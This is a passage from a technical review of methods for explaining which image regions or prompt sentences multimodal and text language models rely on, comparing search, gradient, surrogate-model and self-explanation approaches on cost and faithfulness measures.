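For captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE needs 17.68 GB of GPU memory, LLaVA-CAM 47.17 GB and IGOS++ 96.90 GB. They conclude that EAGLE is practical for modern multimodal models. The gap between EAGLE and IGOS++ varies greatly between tests, though. For questions from MMVP on the same model, EAGLE needs 17.40 GB and IGOS++ only 32.76 GB. On LLaVA-1.5, IGOS++ instead needs more memory for questions (92.90 GB) than for captions (48.18 GB). Methods that read the model's internal values can also use little memory. TAM, which does this without a backward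 pass, needs 18.75 GB to explain single words from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against 18.03 GB for EAGLE.

Much of the memory that gradients use is also avoidable. In *A Good Initialization*, Gu and colleagues measure the gradient methods with and without memory-saving settings, averaging over 100 RePOPE questions:

| Model and method | Memory, original | Memory, with savings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-CAM | 27.1 GB | 16.0 GB | 11.3 s |
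| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IGOS++ | 35.2 GB | 18.4 GB | 22.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TRACE | 7.2 GB | – | 15.8 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-CAM | 37.1 GB | 16.3 GB | 15.4 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IGOS++ | 93.9 GB | 18.9 GB | 22.5 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TRACE | 13.4 GB | – | 22.3 s |

On LLaVA, the settings reduce IGOS++'s memory use from 7 times TRACE's to 1.4 times. One setting freezes the model's weights, so the software doesn't compute derivatives for them. An attribution needs derivatives only for the image, and storing one for each of the seven billion weights would take another 14 GB at two bytes each. Another setting, gradient checkpointing, stores the values of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes longer.

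The settings also limit the longer side of the image to 448 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 loses little, because it works at 336 by 336 pixels. Qwen can process larger images, so the limit may remove details that its original answer depended on.

With the savings, both gradient methods ran on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, so memory doesn't rule out gradients for models of this size. For much larger models, the main obstacle is the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 GB for its weights alone, at two bytes per parameter, whichever method the analyst uses. A backward pass needs more memory still, but such a model wouldn't fit on one card even with a forward-only method.

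The times are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues say that gradient and activation methods solve the speed problem because a few backward passes can produce a map. This is right for a plain input gradient. TRACE took 22.3 seconds for 164 calls, or about 0.14 seconds per forward pass on LLaVA, so a forward and backward pass together should take well under a second. But LLaVA-CAM took 15.4 seconds, as long as about 110 forward passes. It may have used many noisy copies, and its time may include testing masks of different sizes to find one that corrects the answer. Checkpointing also slowed both gradient methods on LLaVA, while the tests scored masks one at a time, so TRACE didn't benefit from running its 32 masks together.

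The simplest gradient methods need little compute but are also the most affected by saturation. IGOS++, a more elaborate gradient method, takes about as long as TRACE on LLaVA and 39% longer on Qwen. A full greedy ranking is much slower than either. Its 4,241 calls on RePOPE would take nearly ten minutes on LLaVA at 0.14 seconds per call, about 26 times as long as IGOS++.

Ten minutes on a rented GPU costs about $0.16 at $1 an hour, while the same number of calls to the closed service in the earlier example costs $17. The closed model is probably far larger than LLaVA, so the two prices aren't for equivalent models. But the difference explains why researchers can run greedy search on hundreds of images with a small open model, while an outsider studying a commercial one has a strong reason to settle for a mask of ten regions.

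## Explaining a closed model with few or no extra calls

An outsider can avoid most of these calls by explaining the closed model without masking its inputs. They can train a small network to explain the model from its past answers, use an open model as a stand-in, or ask the model what it relied on. Nearly all the evidence on these options comes from text models, where the explanations cover sentences of the prompt instead of image regions.

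### Training a network to explain the model

ESCI, a method from Rezaee and colleagues, starts from a log of prompts and the closed model's responses. It splits both into sentences, turns each sentence into a vector with a ready-made encoder, and then trains two networks, one after the other.

The first is an energy model, which gives a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ a number $E(x, y)$ that should be low when they belong together. For each real pair, training minimises:

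$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',y')} e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

Here $(x', y')$ are mismatched pairs, and $\tau$ controls how much a difference in energy counts. Some mismatches use a response from a person or another model, which teaches the network the closed model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a response from a different conversation, so the network learns which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. A network trained only on the first kind picked the true source of a sentence over a distractor on the same topic 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds raised this to 95.4%.

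The second network, the interpreter, takes a prompt, a response and one response sentence $y_T$ to explain. It gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. If we treat those weights as a plain choice of sentences $S$, it learns to minimise:

$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{U \setminus S}, y_T) + \lambda |S|$$

The first two terms correspond to sufficiency and necessity, as in EAGLE's search, and the last keeps the selection short. Unlike EAGLE, this method uses the energy model for scoring, so the finished interpreter needs no calls to the closed model. During training, occasional queries to the closed model with masked prompts can correct the energy model, but the researchers found these optional on standard benchmarks.

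ESCI used 20,000 calls in advance, while LIME used 1,000 for each prompt, so their totals are equal after 20 prompts. That comparison favors ESCI, because the prompts averaged about 15 sentences and removing one sentence at a time would take only 16 calls per prompt. That method would reach 20,000 calls after 1,250 prompts.

In the main test, a model wrote a short biography from a list of facts. Rezaee and colleagues then had it write one text from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining facts, and measured how well each preserved the sentence under study. The score is the difference between the two measurements. Measures of preservation included whether the new text implied the sentence and how likely the model was to write the sentence under forced scoring.

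| What selects the facts | Llama-3.1-8B, implication | Gemma-2-9B, implication | Llama-3.1-8B, likelihood | Gemma-2-9B, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, when asked | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| The explained model, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
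| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

ESCI does much better than random choice and comes close to LIME on implication. On likelihood, matching words between the facts and the sentence does far better than either, which is unsurprising when the task is to restate facts. The score also favours long selections, so an explainer that selected every fact would probably do best, because the model would then write from the full list in one case and from nothing in the other.

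On implication, the score with only the selected facts is exactly 0.180 higher for Gemma than for Llama with all four methods (ESCI, LIME, word matching and Gemini), and the score with the remaining facts is exactly 0.060 higher with all four. Separate measurements on two models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount to three decimal places across four methods, so the Gemma and Llama results shouldn't count as independent until someone explains the pattern.

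Rezaee and colleagues explained only one closed model, GPT-4o-mini, and checked those explanations by comparing ESCI's choices with those of other language models. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" and added "Explain like I'm five." ESCI gave that instruction a weight of 0.82 and the question 0.18, while GPT-4o gave the question 0.70 and the instruction zero. Either weighting could be right, since the answer was about cookies and written for a child. Removing each sentence and calling GPT-4o-mini again would help show which is right.

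The main objection to a trained explainer is that it learns correlations. If the closed model ignores a sentence that normally matters, the explainer will probably still select it, because it never tests what affected that particular answer. Rezaee and colleagues accept that their method is observational, not causal. The explainer can also go out of date when the provider changes the model.

Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, train a network to select a small set of informative words in one step. They use REINFORCE, which tries different selections and makes the high-reward ones more likely. Training needs only the derivatives of the selector's own choices, so the explained model can stay closed. They report better results than other black-box methods, and even than methods that use the model's gradients. The selector also uses knowledge of sentence structure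 to favour words that belong together, which makes the explanations easier to read, but the explained model may rely on words that don't form a phrase.

Both methods work only on text, and no equivalent for large multimodal models seems to have appeared by October 2026. An image version of ESCI would need vectors for image regions instead of sentences, and a log of images with the closed model's answers.

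### Using an open model as a substitute

An analyst who can't compute gradients on a closed model can compute them on an open one and treat the result as an explanation of both. This requires the two models to rely on the same evidence, and giving the same answer doesn't guarantee that. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models, separates three routes to an answer: the relevant part of the image, irrelevant context, and habits learned from language. Suppose two models answer the kettle question with these (invented) probabilities of "yes":

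| Image | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kettle covered | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Hob and mugs covered | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The open model relies on the kettle itself, while the closed model infers a kettle from the rest of the kitchen. A perfect attribution for the open model would therefore mark the kettle, which would be the wrong explanation for the closed model.

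*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often this happens. It tested eleven text models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt, it recorded the log odds of "true", $\log p(\text{true} \mid x) - \log p(\text{false} \mid x)$, and then computed attributions by occlusion, removing one sentence at a time.

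They compared models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. Across all pairs, the median was 0.718 for the log odds and 0.451 for the attributions. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the $r^2$ for attributions fell to 0.168. Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, since it would allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.913.

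Models appear to agree more on answers than on reasons in these results, but the comparison is partly misleading. Suppose two models both give log odds of about +10 to true statements and −10 to false ones, with a standard deviation of 3 around each value. Even if that scatter is unrelated between the models, $r^2$ is 0.84, because both separate true from false. Chlenski and colleagues removed this effect by comparing only questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right. Agreement on log odds then fell to about 0.2, while agreement on attributions was 0.51 to 0.56. Answers therefore don't transfer better than attributions once this effect is removed, but an attribution from another model still misses about half of the variation.

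Gradients on a substitute can mislead because they may misdescribe the open model or because the open model may differ from the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test gradients, but their results for attention are discouraging. Open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, yet one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Ignoring whether a sentence pushed towards "true" or "false" raised this to about 20%. A better predictor was the distance an open model's final vector moved when a passage sentence was removed, which explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. That measurement also depends on removing sentences, so the evidence favours masking the substitute's input over reading its attention.

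Agreement between the two models varied widely across prompts. When Qwen2.5-14B stood in for GPT-4o, they had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. On that same third, a sentence chosen at random would match 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. An analyst can identify these prompts using only Qwen, although Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help.

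A substitute is least reliable for explaining mistakes it doesn't share. On the favourable third of prompts, when a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen correctly, the two models had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, compared with 66–80% when both gave the same wrong answer. An auditor investigating a mistake therefore needs an open model that makes the same mistake.

Models can give similar answers for different reasons. When Chlenski and colleagues varied the instructions in the system prompt, the $r^2$ between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was 0.840 for answers but near zero for attributions. Missing data may exaggerate this gap. In another test, assigning a low value to labels missing from the lists of most likely tokens reduced agreement on attributions between hosted models from 0.521 to 0.133.

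Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, make the best case for substitutes. They run LIME or KernelSHAP on a cheap model and use the result to explain an expensive one such as GPT-4o. Before relying on a substitute, they apply two checks:

1. For up to 50 inputs from the task, they compare its explanations with explanations from the expensive model. The substitute passes if its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on perturbed inputs.
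2. For each new input, both models must give the same answer.

Liu and colleagues report over 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost (9.5% in the version published in 2026). The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the first check rejects substitutes that fall below it. That check can also take up to 50,000 calls to the expensive model, at 1,000 per explanation, so like ESCI it is worthwhile only over many prompts. The second check removes the worst cases in Chlenski and colleagues' data, where only one model is wrong, but it doesn't catch models that give the same answer based on different sentences.

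The evidence for images is thinner. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs the object named in a question and measures how sensitive six multimodal models are to the change. Models from different families tend to be sensitive on the same questions, even though they share no vision encoder. This is encouraging for substitute models, but it only shows agreement on which questions depend on the named object. Two models could still rely on different regions elsewhere in the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) found that degrading an image can weaken a model's support for the correct answer without changing the answer. Checking only whether two models give the same answer would miss differences in how strongly they support it.

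### Asking the model what it used

Asking the model directly takes the fewest calls. A user can send the photograph back with the answer and ask which object, or which bounding box, the answer depended on. This takes one extra call and works even if the model returns only text. Asking for the answer and the box in a single reply avoids the extra call, but if the box comes first, it may change the answer that follows.

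Rezaee and colleagues object that a self-explanation uses the same process the analyst is trying to check. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models can give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer. In their own experiment, they asked models to score the importance of each fact, then removed facts as they had for ESCI. On implication, Gemma's account of its own writing scored 0.289, the best result for that model in the table. Their statement that ESCI does better than self-explanations therefore holds for Llama but not for Gemma. On likelihood, Gemma's account scored only 0.014 and Llama's −0.147, so the facts Llama selected preserved the sentence less well than the ones it left out.

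If a model had special insight into its own reasons, it should explain itself better than other models can. On implication, Gemma did, scoring 0.289 against 0.240 for Gemini and 0.143 for Llama. But Llama scored 0.066 when explaining its own writing, lower than Gemma (0.083) and Gemini (0.120) explaining the same writing. A capable outside model can make a good guess at the reasons from the prompt and the response, and a self-report may be little more than the same kind of guess.

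With images, such a guess is easy to mistake for a faithful account. If a user asks a model what its answer to the kettle question depended on, the model will almost certainly draw a box around the kettle, because the question names it. The closed model in the invented example would do the same, even though covering the kettle barely changes its answer.

The analyst can test the box with a few more calls. They cover the box to get its necessity score, then cover an area of the same size elsewhere for comparison. A third masked image, with only the box visible, gives its sufficiency score. During training, *Evidence-RL* similarly checks whether hiding the evidence region lowers support for a response more than hiding matched regions does.

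With text-only access, the test takes 400 calls, 100 for each of these three images and the original. Greedy search would take 104,000 calls, even with only 25 repeats per mask. The test can confirm or reject the region the model suggested, but after a rejection the analyst still doesn't know which region the model used. The same test works for a region suggested by an open substitute model.

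## Whether forward-only explanations are more faithful

Covering a suggested box shows whether one region matters to one answer. Researchers have to score many explanations to find out whether forward-only methods explain models better than gradients do, and they score three properties. An explanation is faithful if it marks the parts of the image that the answer depends on, plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and well localised if it marks the object the answer names.

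An explanation can have some of the three properties, plausibility, localisation and faithfulness, without having them all. In the last invented example, the closed model infers a kettle from the hob and the mugs, so a map of the kettle would be plausible and well localised, but unfaithful. Most people would take the faithful map, which highlights the hob and the mugs, for an error.

Nobody has a record of which regions a model used, so researchers estimate an explanation's faithfulness by masking regions of the input. The usual measures are insertion AUC, which should be high for a faithful explanation, and deletion AUC, which should be low.

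### Captions and questions

Chen and colleagues presented EAGLE at CVPR 2026 and claim that it consistently beats existing methods on faithfulness. They tested it on four open models against two gradient methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++. The models captioned MS COCO photographs in one sentence and answered questions from MMVP. The table compares EAGLE's score on each measure with the better of the two gradient scores.

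| Task and model | Insertion, gradients | Insertion, EAGLE | Deletion, gradients | Deletion, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.533 | 0.648 | 0.489 | 0.435 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.561 | 0.701 | 0.507 | 0.460 |
| Captions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.627 | 0.767 | 0.573 | 0.465 |
| Questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
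| Questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.734 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| Questions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.735 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.678 |

EAGLE scores best in every comparison. Its insertion score is 25% higher than the better gradient score on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 4% higher on questions to the same model.

In *A Good Initialization*, Gu and colleagues found that greedy search had a larger advantage over IGOS++ on POPE, where the target is a single "yes" or "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the insertion score was 0.775 with IGOS++, 0.931 with greedy search, and 0.935 with greedy search started from a TRACE mask. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 0.788, 0.915 and 0.917. On RePOPE, where the target is the right answer to a question the model got wrong, IGOS++ scored 0.372 for Qwen and greedy search scored 0.806. Starting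 greedy search from a TRACE mask made no real difference for Qwen (0.805), but it raised LLaVA's score from 0.768 to 0.786.

So nearly all of the advantage over gradients on these questions comes from greedy search, and TRACE adds little to the full ranking. Without any further search, TRACE's mask reached an insertion score of 0.891 for Qwen on POPE, but its deletion score was 0.685, worse than the 0.371 for greedy search. This confirms that a search for sufficiency alone often finds regions the model doesn't need.

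### Comparing the rankings with chance

These tables don't include a random ranking, but its insertion and deletion scores should be equal on average if both use the same baseline, because the regions that insertion reveals and those that deletion leaves are both random sets. Insertion minus deletion therefore shows roughly how much better than chance a ranking is.

The next table gives this difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues report. TAM, the activation method, can explain only one token at a time, so it has no entry for whole captions or answers.

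| Method | Whole captions | Object words in captions | MMVP questions | RePOPE mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.014 | −0.060 | 0.002 | −0.046 |
| IGOS++ | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.018 | −0.031 |
| TAM | – | 0.260 | – | −0.046 |
| EAGLE | 0.241 | 0.598 | 0.083 | 0.766 |

LLaVA-CAM does no better than a random ordering of the regions on any of these tasks. IGOS++ and TAM clearly beat random ordering on single words, but on RePOPE all three methods do slightly worse than random. EAGLE does outperform them, but on several tasks they are hardly better than random.

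IGOS++'s weak result is surprising because it optimises the same two quantities as EAGLE. The cause may be the optimisation, the method's settings, or the choice of test cases, which Xing and colleagues had filtered in their own comparisons. The comparison is good evidence against these two gradient methods as Chen and colleagues ran them, but weaker evidence against gradient methods in general.

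### How much of the gain needs a search

RISE also needs only forward passes, but it averages over random masks instead of searching. If forward-only access were the source of the advantage, RISE should share it. In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues ran gradient methods, RISE and search methods side by side. Their detection and grounding tests use Grounding DINO, and their caption test uses 275 MS COCO photographs. These are the insertion scores:

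| Method | Detection, MS COCO | Grounding, RefCOCO | Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gradient method | 0.310 | 0.478 | 0.535 |
| RISE | 0.441 | 0.618 | 0.554 |
| PhaseWin | 0.479 | 0.701 | 0.616 |
| Greedy search | 0.520 | 0.728 | 0.628 |

The best gradient method in the first two columns is ODAM, which is designed for detectors, and in the third it is IGOS++. RISE achieves more than half of greedy search's gain over gradients on the detector, but only a fifth on captions. So for a model that writes text, most of the improvement comes from searching for good sets of regions, not just from running the model forwards on masked images.

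The same pattern holds when the detector makes a mistake. On RefCOCO examples where Grounding DINO picked the wrong object, ODAM scored 0.179, RISE 0.349, greedy search 0.498 and PhaseWin 0.505, with 100 regions for the two search methods.

Florence-2 is closer to a large multimodal model, because it writes its boxes as tokens. On MS COCO, RISE scored 0.748 on insertion, PhaseWin 0.762 and greedy search 0.768, so the search methods improved the score only slightly. Greedy search helped much more with deletion on RefCOCO, where it lowered the score to 0.116 from RISE's 0.351. The Florence-2 comparison includes no gradient methods, so it can't show whether forward-only methods do better than they do on boxes written as tokens.

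### The search optimises its own test

The most serious objection to these results is that search methods optimise almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure. For regions of equal size, the two scores for an order $\pi$ are:

$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} f(\pi_{:r}), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} f(U \setminus \pi_{:r})$$

EAGLE looks for the order with the largest sum of combined scores $F(\pi_{:r})$. Dividing that sum by $n$ gives:

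$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} F(\pi_{:r}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \big[ f(\pi_{:r}) + f(U) - f(U \setminus \pi_{:r}) \big] = \text{Ins} - \text{Del} + f(U)$$

The last term is the score of the full image, which is the same for every order. EAGLE therefore aims to maximise insertion minus deletion, the same difference that measures how far a ranking beats chance. Superpixels vary in size, so the match is only approximate if the evaluation weights regions by area. RISE, LLaVA-CAM and TAM don't aim to maximise this difference.

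In Chen and colleagues' own tests on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, searching on sufficiency alone gave an insertion score of 0.698 and a deletion score of 0.525. Searching on necessity alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, and using both gave 0.701 and 0.460. As with Visual Precision Search, each criterion mainly improved its own measure.

Gu and colleagues treat it as a strength that ordered search "directly optimizes the object that insertion and deletion replay". This is a fair defence if the user wants to know which regions preserve the model's answer when everything else is hidden, because any set that preserves it is correct, however the analyst found it.

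The defence fails if the question is which regions the model relied on when given the whole photograph. Insertion and deletion are then only indirect evidence, and a method can improve its score on them without identifying those regions more accurately. In the kitchen with five regions, insertion gives higher scores to rankings that start with the hob, even if the model relies mostly on the kettle when given the whole photograph.

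### Measures the search does not optimise

The pointing game is the best reply to the circularity objection. It takes the highest point on a map for a word such as "kettle" and checks whether the point lies on the object. The search never sees the outlines that people drew around the objects, so it can't have optimised this result. Chen and colleagues report how often each method's highest point fell inside the outline:

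| Model | LLaVA-CAM | TAM | IGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.3% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.2% | 43.8% | 49.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 40.6% | 59.6% | 73.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 22.1% | 46.5% | 51.8% | 77.6% |

EAGLE's top region lands on the named object about three times in four, which makes it much more likely that the search finds real evidence. If EAGLE did well on insertion only by finding odd arrangements of black patches that push the model towards a word, we would have no reason to expect its top region to land on that object.

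But the pointing game measures localisation, so it has the same weakness as comparing TAM's maps with people's outlines. It also checks only the highest-scoring region of each map, so it doesn't test the order of the other 63.

RISE does almost as well as greedy search on the detector version of the pointing game. Gu and colleagues report in *PhaseWin* that the highest point of RISE's map fell on the object in 95.0% of MS COCO cases, against 98.4% for greedy search and 54.3% for ODAM. A stricter version, the energy pointing game, measures the share of the map's total value inside the object's box. On rare objects from the LVIS dataset, ODAM scored 0.205, ahead of greedy search with 50 regions (0.144) and with 100 (0.179). On MS COCO, ODAM and greedy search were level.

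Another measure, μ-fidelity, comes closer to faithfulness. The analyst draws random sets of regions and, for each set $S$, adds up the map's values $a_i$ inside it. The measure is the correlation between these totals and the fall in the target score when the set is covered:

$$\mu = \text{corr}_S\Big( \sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(U) - f(U \setminus S) \Big)$$

A map scores well if its numbers predict the effect of masks that nobody chose for their high scores. Gu and colleagues measured this on ImageNet photographs that two image classifiers had labelled correctly:

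| Method | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, CLIP ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, CLIP RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.440 | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.179 | 0.222 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.151 | 0.173 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.172 | 0.205 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.174 | 0.210 |

On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search has nearly twice the insertion score of a plain gradient but a slightly lower μ-fidelity. On the other classifier, IGOS++ comes first. RISE comes last on both, although it measures the effects of random masks directly.

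Defenders of search can reply that μ-fidelity evaluates the numbers on the map, whereas search mainly produces a ranking. The rule that turns the ranking into numbers can give an important region the same value as a bare wall, as it did with the kettle's handle, so a better rule might raise the score. All the correlations are also low, so none of these maps predicts the effect of a random mask well. The tests cover only classifiers, so they don't show what would happen with a caption. Search is clearly more faithful on the measures it optimises, but not on μ-fidelity.

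### Correcting wrong answers

If an explanation identifies the cause of a mistake, removing that cause should correct the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on RePOPE questions that the models got wrong, gradually removing regions and checking the written answer after each step. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE corrected 73.9% of the mistakes by removing at most a tenth of the regions, compared with 35.4% for LLaVA-CAM, 32.4% for IGOS++ and 22.4% for TAM. On the other three models, EAGLE corrected between 77.5% and 80.4%.

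Some individual cases are convincing. Covering the surfboard that LLaVA-1.5 had mistaken for a snowboard changed the model's answer to "No". InternVL3.5 had missed a spoon lying partly under a fork, but detected it once EAGLE covered the head of the fork. In both cases most of the photograph stays visible, and the change suggests a specific confusion that an engineer could look for in other images.

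In *A Good Initialization*, Gu and colleagues use a test that looks harder for TRACE, which gets one attempt with a mask of ten regions. The other methods rank all the regions, and a mistake counts as repaired if using any number of their top-ranked regions corrects it.

| Method | Attempts per mistake | Qwen2.5-VL-3B repaired | LLaVA-1.5-7B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Every length | 69.6% | 68.3% |
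| IGOS++ | Every length | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| Greedy search | Every length | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CoPAIR mask | One | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| TRACE mask | One | 94.4% | 96.0% |

LLaVA-CAM repairs about 70% of the mistakes, even though its rankings on these questions score no better than chance on insertion and deletion. A random ranking might therefore do about as well if it were also tested at every length.

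TRACE's success is partly built into the test. TRACE scores each mask by the probability of the right answer and keeps the highest. With only "Yes" and "No" to choose from, a mask repairs the mistake roughly when that probability passes one half. The single attempt thus comes after about 160 others, on nearly the same criterion. Suppose that 2% of random ten-region masks would correct any given mistake. The chance that at least one of 160 would do so is:

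$$1 - 0.98^{160} \approx 0.96$$

Picking the best of 160 random masks could then match TRACE's repair rate for LLaVA. The real percentage could be much lower than 2%, which would mean the repairs were due to TRACE. But the repair results include no random masks for comparison.

A mask can also correct a wrong "Yes" simply by hiding most of the image. If a model wrongly reports a snowboard, hiding 54 of 64 regions will probably remove the surfboard along with most of the beach, and "No" is a natural answer to a nearly black picture. A mask that turns a wrong "No" into "Yes" is better evidence, because some visible region has to suggest the object. Reporting the two kinds of mistake separately would show how much of the 94.4% and 96.0% comes from correcting wrong "Yes" answers.

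The two papers also report different results for the baselines. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report that IGOS++ corrected 37.5% of mistakes within the 10% limit, while Gu and colleagues report 9.0%. For greedy search, the figures are 77.5% and 67.0%. Gu and colleagues say they follow EAGLE's protocol, but they describe it as keeping the top-ranked regions, while Chen and colleagues describe removing regions. This may explain part of the disagreement, because keeping a tenth of a photograph is very different from removing a tenth. Search is well ahead in both papers, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the set-up.

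### Masked images are strange images

All of these measures assume that the model's response to a masked image is evidence of how it responds to the original. Training images rarely consist of a few coloured patches on a black background, so the masked image's unnatural appearance may cause part of any fall in the target score.

Gradient methods that work on the unmasked image avoid this problem when producing the map, but the problem returns when researchers evaluate the map by insertion and deletion. The choice of baseline matters both in producing maps and in evaluating them.

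Odd shapes in the masks distort search more than averaging, because search looks for the highest score. Suppose these shapes shift each mask's target score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaged over 160 masks, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.004. The largest of the 160 shifts will typically be about 0.13, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring mask tends to include some of that shift in its result. Repeating the call doesn't help, since the same mask produces the same shift every time.

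An analyst can test for this by re-scoring the result with a baseline that the search didn't use. If a search with black patches finds ten regions that give "yes" a probability of 0.90, those regions should still give "yes" a high probability when the rest of the image is blurred or grey. Checking one mask takes one call per baseline. Retraining the model on masked images would make them less unusual inputs, but it is expensive and produces a different model from the one the analyst wanted to explain.

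Questions whose right answer is "No" are also hard to explain with a map, because the absence of a kettle isn't located anywhere in the photograph. The model may answer "No" to a black image as confidently as to the full one, so a sufficiency score can be high for any set of regions that doesn't suggest a kettle. A map can still show which regions counted against the answer, as with the surfboard.

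### More than one set can carry the answer

More than one mask may pass these tests. Gu and colleagues ran TRACE with different mask sizes on 100 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified correctly, then compared the chosen regions using the Jaccard index. This is the number of regions two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no regions in common.

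The index ranged from 0.19 to 0.33. For example, when they asked for ten regions and took the top eight, about 3.7 of those matched the eight that TRACE chose when asked for eight. Two random sets of eight would share one region on average, so the agreement is well above chance, but more than half of the regions changed. The insertion scores hardly changed, staying between 0.860 and 0.872 for masks of 4 to 16 regions when greedy search completed each ranking.

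This may be because the photographs contain several sets of regions that are each enough for the answer, as a picture with two kettles would, or because TRACE, with its budget of 160 masks, finds a different imperfect set each time. Running TRACE repeatedly with the same mask size and different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations. If several masks keep scoring well under different baselines, the evidence is redundant, and the analyst should report more than one.

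A mask of ten regions shows that these regions are enough for the answer under a particular baseline, but not that the model used them or ignored the rest. A carmaker that treats one TRACE mask as the reason its model braked could fix the wrong thing. These results come from an image classifier, so the overlap on multimodal models could be higher or lower.

### Open models with exact scores

The papers on EAGLE, TRACE and PhaseWin all rely on exact scores from small open models. None of their comparisons with gradients used a closed model. Outsiders can't run gradient methods on closed models, so only the provider could check whether search beats gradients on GPT-6 Astra.

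Tests on closed models do exist, but the PixelSHAP experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini mostly measured localisation, so they say less about faithfulness.

Greedy search may also lose some or all of its advantage over random masks when a service returns only text, because it then needs many repeated calls for each mask and RISE does not. The ranking of methods in these papers therefore needs a new test before it can be applied to text-only services.

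Researchers could run that test on an open model such as Qwen. They would hide its probabilities from every method, give each method the same number of text-only calls, and then use the probabilities to score the regions each method chose.
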